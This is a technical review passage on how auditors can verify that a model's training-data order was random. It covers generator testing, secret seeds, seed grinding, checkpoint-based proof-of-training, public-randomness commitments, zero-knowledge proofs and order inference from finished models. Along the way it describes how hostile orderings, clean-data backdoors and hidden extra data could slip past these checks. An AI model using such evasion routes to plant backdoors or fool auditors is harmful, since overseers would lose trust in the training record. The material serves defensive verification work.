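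Testing the generator has a more basic limitation for shuffles, because random numbers can still produce a hostile order. Suppose the stored data are already in random order, and a rigged generator produces exactly the numbers that make the shuffle sort them by loss. Because the starting order is random, those numbers are random too, and they will pass any test that uses only the numbers. To detect the attack, the auditor has to check which examples the shuffle puts where.

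### RNGGuard

Running the full set of NIST tests takes hours, so Dahiya and colleagues consider it impractical during training. RNGGuard, the tool that Prabhu and colleagues built for PyTorch, runs much smaller tests and also replaces weak generators.

Before training, RNGGuard analyses the library's source code with CodeQL, a program for searching code by its structure. It starts from a short list of basic random functions, including the one that produces shuffles, and finds every other function that depends on them. The user then loads RNGGuard at the start of the training script, before any other library. Python keeps one copy of each loaded library in memory, so when RNGGuard replaces a function in that copy, the rest of the program uses the replacement.

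In static mode, RNGGuard enforces rules without testing any numbers. If a program calls a random function without specifying a generator, RNGGuard supplies one seeded by the operating system. For private training, it substitutes a cryptographically secure generator. In dynamic mode, it also collects samples of 100 values and compares them with the distribution they should follow. It uses a chi-square test for whole numbers and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, for continuous ones. It warns if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

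Prabhu and colleagues measured the time for one epoch of training a small ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Set-up | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| Without RNGGuard | 15 s | 55 s |
| Static mode | 22 s | About 64 s |
| Dynamic mode, training waits for each test | 132 s | 571 s |
| Dynamic mode, tests run alongside training | Not reported | 374 s |
| The same, testing every tenth sequence | Not reported | 108 s |

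RNGGuard's static mode is fast enough for routine use, while full testing makes training roughly nine or ten times slower. Protecting only the shuffle should add very little time, because a program normally shuffles once per epoch. Shuffling a list of 1,000 items took 0.01 milliseconds without RNGGuard and 0.5 milliseconds with tests.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 100 values has little power against subtle attacks. If an attacker makes one in five negative values positive, a tenth of the noise distribution shifts, but the test needs a gap of about 0.16 at this threshold, so most single tests would miss the change. The auditor might notice more warnings than usual, but would have to count them, because an untampered generator also triggers a warning in 1% of tests.

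The researchers tested RNGGuard against an attack on a model's initial weights. They altered a PyTorch function so that it drew the weights from a flat distribution instead of a bell curve. RNGGuard detected the change and restored the correct behaviour. This attack is much easier to detect than a hostile shuffle, because a flat distribution has the wrong shape whatever the data are. A complete list of shuffled indices contains each index once, so counting its values gives the same even result for any order, including a sorted one.

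For shuffles, RNGGuard is therefore most useful for enforcing good seeds and generators. It can't protect against an attacker who can alter the training script, since the attacker can remove it. To protect libraries against tampering, Prabhu and colleagues mention in-toto and Sigstore, two systems for verifying that software comes from its stated source and hasn't been modified. These would make it harder to replace the sampler, but they don't help if the original code is faulty.

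### Secret seeds and repeatable runs

Researchers often fix a seed and publish it with their code so that others can repeat their results, which conflicts with the secrecy a late shuffle needs. Bethard (2022) also criticizes the practice on scientific grounds. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, he classes using a single fixed seed for replicability as risky, and he reports finding this or another risky use of seeds in more than half of the 85 recent language-processing papers he examined.

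Most of the conflict disappears if the trainer records the seed and keeps it secret until the run ends. The operating system can supply a fresh seed from a range too large for anyone to try every value. The trainer stores the seed where only the training job and the auditor can read it, then publishes it with the finished model. An attacker who learns the order after training can no longer use it to arrange the data.

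The seed can leak in the meantime, for example through a settings file or a log. Checkpoints are another risk because they may store the states of the random number generators, which a run needs to continue the same random sequence after a crash. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.training.rng*, a documentation page for part of a training toolkit, describes tools for saving and restoring these states in Python, NumPy and PyTorch. Anyone who can read such a state can work out the numbers that follow, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run may reveal the order of the remaining data. Trainers often share checkpoints more widely than settings files, so they should remove or encrypt the generator states before sharing them.

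Using separate seeds for the data order, the initial weights and any privacy noise also helps, because the trainer can then release the order seed without revealing the others. The order seed for a DP-SGD run should still stay secret, because the privacy guarantee may depend on never revealing the batches.

RNGGuard gives secrecy priority over repeatability. When a program specifies no generator, RNGGuard takes a seed from the operating system, so the data order presumably differs in each run, even if the programmer set a fixed seed for the whole program. Anyone who wants repeatable runs would have to pass a generator explicitly or record the seeds that RNGGuard supplies.

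### A favourable seed among many honest ones

None of these checks can detect a trainer who tries many seeds and keeps the one with the most convenient result. The chosen order came from a correctly run shuffle, so an auditor who recomputes it will find a match.

Statistical tests also fail to detect a trainer who picks a seed for its outcome. Suppose an auditor's tests together reject 1% of honest orders. A trainer tries 100 seeds and keeps a model that wrongly denies a particular applicant a loan. If that outcome is unrelated to what the tests measure, the chosen order still has a 99% chance of passing. If it fails, the trainer can use another seed that gave the same outcome. Stricter tests would not help, because they would reject honest orders as often as chosen ones.

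A partial exception occurs when the trainer selects for the same property that the auditor measures. Among 10,000 random orders of 390 batches, the one closest to a low-to-high sort has a correlation with position of about 0.2. An auditor who investigates anything above 0.15 would notice it. But the trainer can run the same test first and choose an order just below the limit. Such an order is very far from the fully sorted orders in the published attacks.

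The value of a seed also doesn't show whether the trainer chose it to get a favourable result. The seed 3407, which Picard put in the title of his paper on seed selection, looks no more suspicious than 42. Records of many discarded runs don't prove manipulation, because trainers also have legitimate reasons to try several seeds. Bethard, for example, considers it safe to choose a seed as part of the ordinary search for good training settings. To rule out a favourable choice, the trainer has to give up the freedom to choose the seed, for instance by committing publicly to one that someone else helped to determine.

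## Proving to an outsider that the data order was random

Checking whether a trainer shuffled the data honestly is harder for an outsider than for an auditor inside the company, because the trainer controls the code, the log and the checkpoints and can falsify all of them. The outsider could repeat the whole run, but a government repeating every model's run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol that needs less computing power. The trainer fixes the data order by a public rule before training, and a verifier later checks whether the saved checkpoints fit that order.

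### A seed computed from the data

The protocol works as follows:

1. The trainer hashes every training example, then hashes the list of results together with a 32-bit number of their choice. The final hash is the seed.
2. Public pseudorandom generators turn the seed into the model's initial weights and the data order.
3. The trainer trains in that order and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. The examples between two checkpoints form a segment, and the examples at the very end of the order stay out of training as a validation set.
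4. The trainer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
5. The verifier recomputes the seed, the initial weights and the order, runs cheap statistical tests on every segment, and retrains the suspicious segments plus a few random ones.

In symbols, with $H$ for the hash function, $d_i$ for the examples, $r$ for the trainer's number and $\|$ for joining,

$$\text{seed} = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_N)\,\|\,r\big)$$

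Changing one letter in one example gives an unrelated seed and therefore an unrelated order. A trainer therefore can't look at the order and then rearrange the data file to cancel the shuffle, because rearranging the file changes the shuffle. It is also much harder to forge a training log. If a trainer leaves an embarrassing photograph out of the log, the order has to be computed from a dataset without that photograph, and the real checkpoints wouldn't fit that order.

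When the verifier retrains segment $i$, they start from the saved parameters $W_{i-1}$, arrive at some $\hat W_i$, and compare this with the reported $W_i$:

$$\frac{\|\hat W_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac12\big(\|\hat W_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\big)}$$

This measure is the disagreement divided by the distance the model's weights moved during the segment, and the verifier has to set a tolerance for rounding differences.

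### What a checkpoint remembers

Retraining is expensive, so Choi and colleagues use a cheaper test on every segment. Language models do slightly better on text they have just trained on than on new text, and this advantage fades as training continues. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the memorisation score is

$$M(d,W) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V} L_v(W) - L_d(W)$$

where $V$ is the validation set. A positive score means that the model handles $d$ better than it handles typical unseen text. Some texts are simply easier than others, so the test uses the change between neighbouring checkpoints, $\Delta_i(d) = M(d,W_i)-M(d,W_{i-1})$.

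To test the claimed order, the verifier picks random examples from segment $i$ and counts how many have a $\Delta_i$ above the median for the whole training set. If the claimed order had nothing to do with the real one, each example would have a 50% chance of being above the median, so with 100 examples, a count of 65 or more would happen only about 0.2% of the time.

Choi and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint after every 1,000 of its 18,000 steps. On average, the model had memorised each segment of the data best at the checkpoint immediately after training on it. The pattern disappeared when they scored the checkpoints against a different random order. A run with two epochs, each in its own order, also showed the pattern.

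Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers publish the exact data order. The effect was clearer in larger models, where sampling 0.1% of the data could be enough to see it. Near the end of training, it almost vanished in the smallest model but remained visible in the largest. They connect the fading to the shrinking learning rate. This makes the fading less of a problem, because examples that leave no trace for this reason also have little influence on the model.

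Passing the order test shows only that the claimed order is roughly right. Suppose 60% of the examples in an honest segment score above the median. If the trainer swapped a tenth of the segment's examples for other data, the share would drop to about 59%, which is still clearly above 50% in a large sample. The test also can't detect the order within a segment, as Choi and colleagues note. In the GPT-2 run, a trainer could have sorted the 1,000 batches of each segment by loss, and only retraining could have exposed it.

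A related test estimates how much of a segment the trainer skipped. The verifier finds the range that contains the lowest tenth of the $\Delta_i$ values in the validation set. Few examples that the model trained on fall in this range, but a tenth of any skipped examples should. If 1% of the sampled examples fall there, the trainer skipped at most about a tenth of the segment. With a 1% sample, the test distinguished honest GPT-2 segments from ones missing only 5% of the data. It gave no useful limit on the skipped fraction for the smallest Pythia model.

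### The 1.3% and what it leaves out

For each segment, the verifier computes the losses of a 1% sample at the checkpoints before and after the segment, along with the losses of equally large samples of validation and general training data. This requires four loss computations per hundred examples. Choi and colleagues assume that a loss takes a third as much computation as a gradient, so the total is $4\times 1\%/3$, or about 1.3% of the training computation.

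The figure doesn't include retraining. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so each one that the verifier retrains adds another 5.6%.

The tests that take little compute are good at catching crude forgeries. Choi and colleagues spliced the start of one GPT-2 run onto the end of another, which produced a jump in the weights and a model that showed no memorisation of the data from before the join. They also made fake checkpoints by averaging two real ones, and these showed no sign of memorising their supposed training data.

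Hidden extra data is harder to catch, because the verifier can't compute the loss on examples they don't know about. Adding 50% extra web text or 5% extra computer code to one segment made the weights move suspiciously far, and retraining confirmed the mismatch. In the smallest Pythia model, retraining detected an addition of one thirty-second. Choi and colleagues warn that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, so the protocol can't yet detect backdoors.

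The protocol has the same gap for the clean-data backdoors of Shumailov and colleagues, because their three to five chosen batches make up at most 0.5% of a 1,000-step segment. It can give good evidence against a hostile order that runs throughout training, but a few chosen batches would probably go undetected unless the verifier happened to retrain the segment containing them and the difference exceeded the tolerance.

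Choi and colleagues list other limits of their protocol. The verifier needs hardware that can reproduce the segments, and has to see the data, the code and the weights. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist before training starts. A trainer might also hide a suspicious jump in the weights by using a lower learning rate than the one reported. The tests are heuristics with no proof of security, and all the experiments used language models.

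### Trying many seeds

The trainer's 32-bit number $r$ lets them run several experiments on the same data, but it also gives them about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from. If a property occurs in one random order out of $2^k$, a trainer who tries $2^k$ seeds will find it once on average, and at least once with probability about 63%. Cryptographers call this search grinding.

Grinding, or trying seeds until one gives a favorable order, takes little compute when the trainer can judge an order without training on it. Suppose the learning rate falls to zero by the end of training, and the trainer wants the model to learn almost nothing from four particular documents. The trainer can look for a seed that puts all four in the last 1% of the order, which happens in about one shuffle out of 100 million. Shuffling 50,000 examples takes roughly half a millisecond, so one processor would need about 14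 hours to find such a seed. The order would still pass verification because it came from the correct rule.

Searching over seeds cannot produce patterns that involve the whole dataset. Among all 4.3 billion seeds, the order of 390 batches closest to a low-to-high sort would have a correlation with position of only about 0.3. A complete sort of 50,000 examples has a probability of around $2^{-708{,}000}$, so no search will find one.

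Trying many seeds to get a particular result in the finished model takes far more compute, because each seed needs its own training run. A trainer could narrow the search by testing seeds on a small surrogate model, but this might not help much, because models trained with the same data order may make different mistakes.

Shortening $r$ wouldn't solve the problem, because the seed depends on every byte of the data and a trainer can get a new seed by adding a space to the end of a document. Choi and colleagues designed the rule to stop a trainer from finding a second dataset that explains the same model, and grinding through seeds doesn't help a trainer do that. Proving that nobody picked a convenient order requires a seed that depends partly on something the trainer can't control.

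### Letting a later public value decide

The trainer can get such an ingredient by fixing everything else first:

1. The trainer publishes a commitment, which is a hash of the data, the code and all the settings, including when training will stop.
2. A public source of randomness later publishes a value that nobody could have predicted at the time of the commitment.
3. The seed is the hash of the commitment and the public value together.

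By the time the trainer can compute the order, they can no longer change the data, and changing the commitment would be visible. Trying other seeds is pointless because only one is valid. The settings also have to be in the commitment. Otherwise, the trainer could, for example, pick the batch size after seeing the public value, which would give them a few more orders to choose from.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme for paid training on a blockchain. The random seed is a hash of the previous block and the trainer's identity, so nobody can prepare a model for it in advance. The verifier retrains randomly chosen stages with the same seed. A trainer who could register many identities might still be able to choose among the resulting seeds. The penalties are designed to deter trainers who want to save computation, so they may not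 deter someone who profits from a particular model.

The timing of the commitment needs care, because a trainer who can backdate it can choose the data after seeing the public value. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) works out this timing in detail for a different problem. Its protocol, NoCherry, selects audit samples from private data, such as the questions in a secret AI benchmark. The paper doesn't apply NoCherry to training batches, but the steps before the selection would be much the same.

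In NoCherry, the data's owner commits to the data by sending a list of hashes to several independent servers, which record when it arrived. The commitment names the current round of drand, a network of organisations that jointly publish a new random value every three seconds. The value published two rounds later decides the sample, and a server has to reject a commitment that arrives too late. Backdating fails as long as at least one of the servers that the auditor requires is honest, and the random value is safe unless enough members of the network collude to control it.

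Karamuk and colleagues also show that a public value doesn't stop grinding if the owner can make several commitments. Suppose ten of 1,000 items are bad and the audit examines 100. With one commitment, the audit misses all the bad items 35% of the time. If the owner secretly registers five slightly different commitments and shows only the one with the most favorable sample, the audit misses them all 88% of the time.

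Their remedy is to agree on a name for the audit beforehand and let each server accept only one commitment under that name. The auditor then checks the servers directly to see what they registered, so the owner can't abandon an unfavorable draw and blame a technical fault. The drawback is that a genuine fault also fails the audit.

This rule would need some changes for training. Large runs often crash, and a developer won't accept a rule that lets a crash invalidate months of work. After a crash, the trainer would have to resume with the same seed, or restart under a new name and disclose the abandoned run. Without this requirement, a trainer could train ten models under ten commitments and publish only the one with the preferred behaviour. Each attempt would require a full run, but that is no obstacle for a small credit-scoring model.

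Public randomness also reveals the order to anyone who has the data, which would undo the privacy benefit of secret batches in DP-SGD. The trainer can avoid this by including a secret number in the original commitment and hashing it with the public value to produce the seed. The trainer still can't choose the order, and only an auditor who receives the secret can recompute it. In private training, that auditor has to be someone the privacy guarantee doesn't need to protect against.

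### Proofs that keep the data hidden

All the checks so far require someone outside the company to see the training data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a verifier check cryptographically that a computation followed certain rules, without seeing its private inputs. A trainer can in principle use one to prove that each update came from the right batch of a committed dataset. But the proof must also cover how the trainer picked the batch, because an attacker who hand-picks batches can still compute every update correctly.

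zkUnlearner, by Wang and colleagues, proves that a model was retrained without certain data. It uses a verifiable random function to pick the training examples. The trainer uses a secret key to turn each input into one random-looking value, along with a proof that the value is correct, which anyone with the matching public key can check. Because these values determine which examples are used, the trainer can't search for a batch that imitates a forbidden one.

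Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of verifiable randomness by counting the available batches. With 1,024 examples, one of them forbidden, and batches of ten, a trainer who can choose freely has about $3\times10^{23}$ batches to search. With verifiable randomness, the trainer has only 103 batches per epoch and must use them as drawn. How much safer this is depends on how often a random batch is close enough, which they leave as an open question.

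The published formula takes the remainder after dividing the random value by $N-1$, which has only $N-1$ possible results, so one of the $N$ examples would never enter a batch. The trainer could also generate the random values before committing to the data, then arrange the examples to suit them. Committing to the data first, then feeding the function a public value released afterwards, would prevent this.

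Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply zero-knowledge proofs to language models. They use LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains small matrices added to it, which greatly reduces the amount of computation to prove. Their system offers two ways of choosing batches:

- In **public mode**, the batches follow from a published seed, and anyone can recompute which examples each one contains.
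- In **private mode**, the batches stay hidden. The trainer proves that every example belongs to the committed dataset and that the selection respects agreed quotas, such as a maximum share of medical text.

An outsider can check the order only in public mode, and even then the seed has to come from a source the trainer doesn't control. In private mode, a trainer who picks the hidden seed could try many seeds before choosing one. The quotas would limit how lopsided an epoch could become, but they don't constrain the order of the batches within it.

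The table shows the reported costs.

| System | What it trains | Time to prove one step | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkUnlearner | Linear regression with 4 inputs | 0.37 s | 0.2 s | 192 bytes |
| zkUnlearner | Network with 4 inputs, 4 hidden units and 4 outputs | 0.94 s | 0.2 s | 192 bytes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | LoRA of rank 8, texts of 2,048 tokens | 16.8 s | 0.18 s for the whole run | 4.1 MB for the whole run |
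| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | LoRA of rank 16, same length | 31.2 s | 0.18 s for the whole run | Not listed separately |

The zkUnlearner models are tiny. The network has about 40 parameters, and even at that size, proving the roughly 39,000 steps of a typical CIFAR-10 run would take about ten hours. This estimate is based on times for batches of 50 on an ordinary desktop processor, and it doesn't include the time needed for the verifiable random function.

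The fine-tuning figures look far more practical. Proving 10,000 steps in sequence at 16.8 seconds each would take about two days, and private mode adds 6.4%. But Akgül and colleagues don't give the size of the base model, so these times are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues put the overhead of zero-knowledge machine learning at no less than 1,000 times the original computation. At 1,000 times, a 16.8-second proof corresponds to a training step of 17 milliseconds, which is very fast for a language model processing 64 texts at once. Either the base model was small or the proofs took much less computation than that estimate implies. Akgül and colleagues say that full-parameter fine-tuning still takes a lot of computation to prove, and pretraining would take more.

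### Reading the order from the finished model

Even if the trainer provides no checkpoints or proofs, the finished model contains faint traces of its data order, because language models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to text from late in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to show that one model derives from another. The title compares a model to a palimpsest, a parchment on which later writing covers earlier writing that someone has scraped off.

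The test takes a list of training texts $x_i$ with their positions $t_i$ in the run and computes the rank correlation

$$\rho\big(\log p(x_i),\; t_i\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the suspect model gives to the text. If the original developer shuffled the data and the suspect model has no connection to that run, the correlation should be zero apart from chance. Subtracting the log-probabilities from an unrelated model removes much of the variation between easy and hard texts, and cuts the number of texts needed by about a factor of ten.

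The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can use up to a million texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues examined over 40 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned from Pythia and from OLMo, another family of open models. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing a correlation that strong in an unrelated model was at most one in 100 million. An OLMo model still showed traces of the order of its first epoch after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens.

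The method has already exposed an error in the training record of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, which many researchers had used to study how training works. According to its documentation, the model was trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but its probabilities matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a $p$-value of $10^{-60}$.

An auditor could use the test in the same way against a trainer who hands over a false log. If the trainer used a sorted order and submitted a random one, the model's probabilities should not correlate with the submitted order. The auditor would need many texts, because chance correlations are about $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ texts. If an honest log would give a correlation of 0.01, the auditor would need about 250,000 texts for that correlation to be five standard deviations from zero. A correlation of 0.001 would require 25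 million.

But the test can't show that the order in an accurate log is random, because it assumes this. If a trainer sorted the texts from hard to easy, almost any language model would give higher probabilities to the later ones, and the test could falsely link the run to unrelated models. An auditor can therefore check for sorting by measuring the correlation between the logged order and an unrelated model's probabilities. A clear correlation would mean that the logged order is sorted. An internal auditor would make the same check by comparing each text's loss under a fixed checkpoint with its position in the order.

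The test also can't detect a few deliberately chosen batches. A correlation of 0.1 or less is too weak to show where any single text appeared, and replacing five batches out of thousands would hardly change it. The test's advantage is that it needs only the model's probabilities and part of the log. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants to keep the data secret could disclose just the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. However, a dishonest trainer could keep those articles in random order and manipulate the rest of the data.

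The model's internal activations also contain information about order, though so far only on a coarse scale. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (*Fresh in memory*, 2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters in six stages, each on facts about different people under made-up names. A simple classifier that read the activations could tell whether a name came from the first or last stage with about 90% accuracy, including names it had not seen before. After the model trained for 30 more epochs on all the data mixed together, the classifier was still right about 63% of the time. When the researchers mixed the data from the beginning, the classifier did no better than guessing.

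An auditor might use such a classifier to check a claim that a trainer mixed two sources thoroughly. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues had an easier task, because their six groups contained the same kind of facts and differed only in when the model saw them. If a trainer had put all the medical texts before all the legal ones, the classifier could separate the two groups by subject alone. The auditor would need groups that differ only in their suspected position, and would have to guess the trainer's arrangement to choose them.
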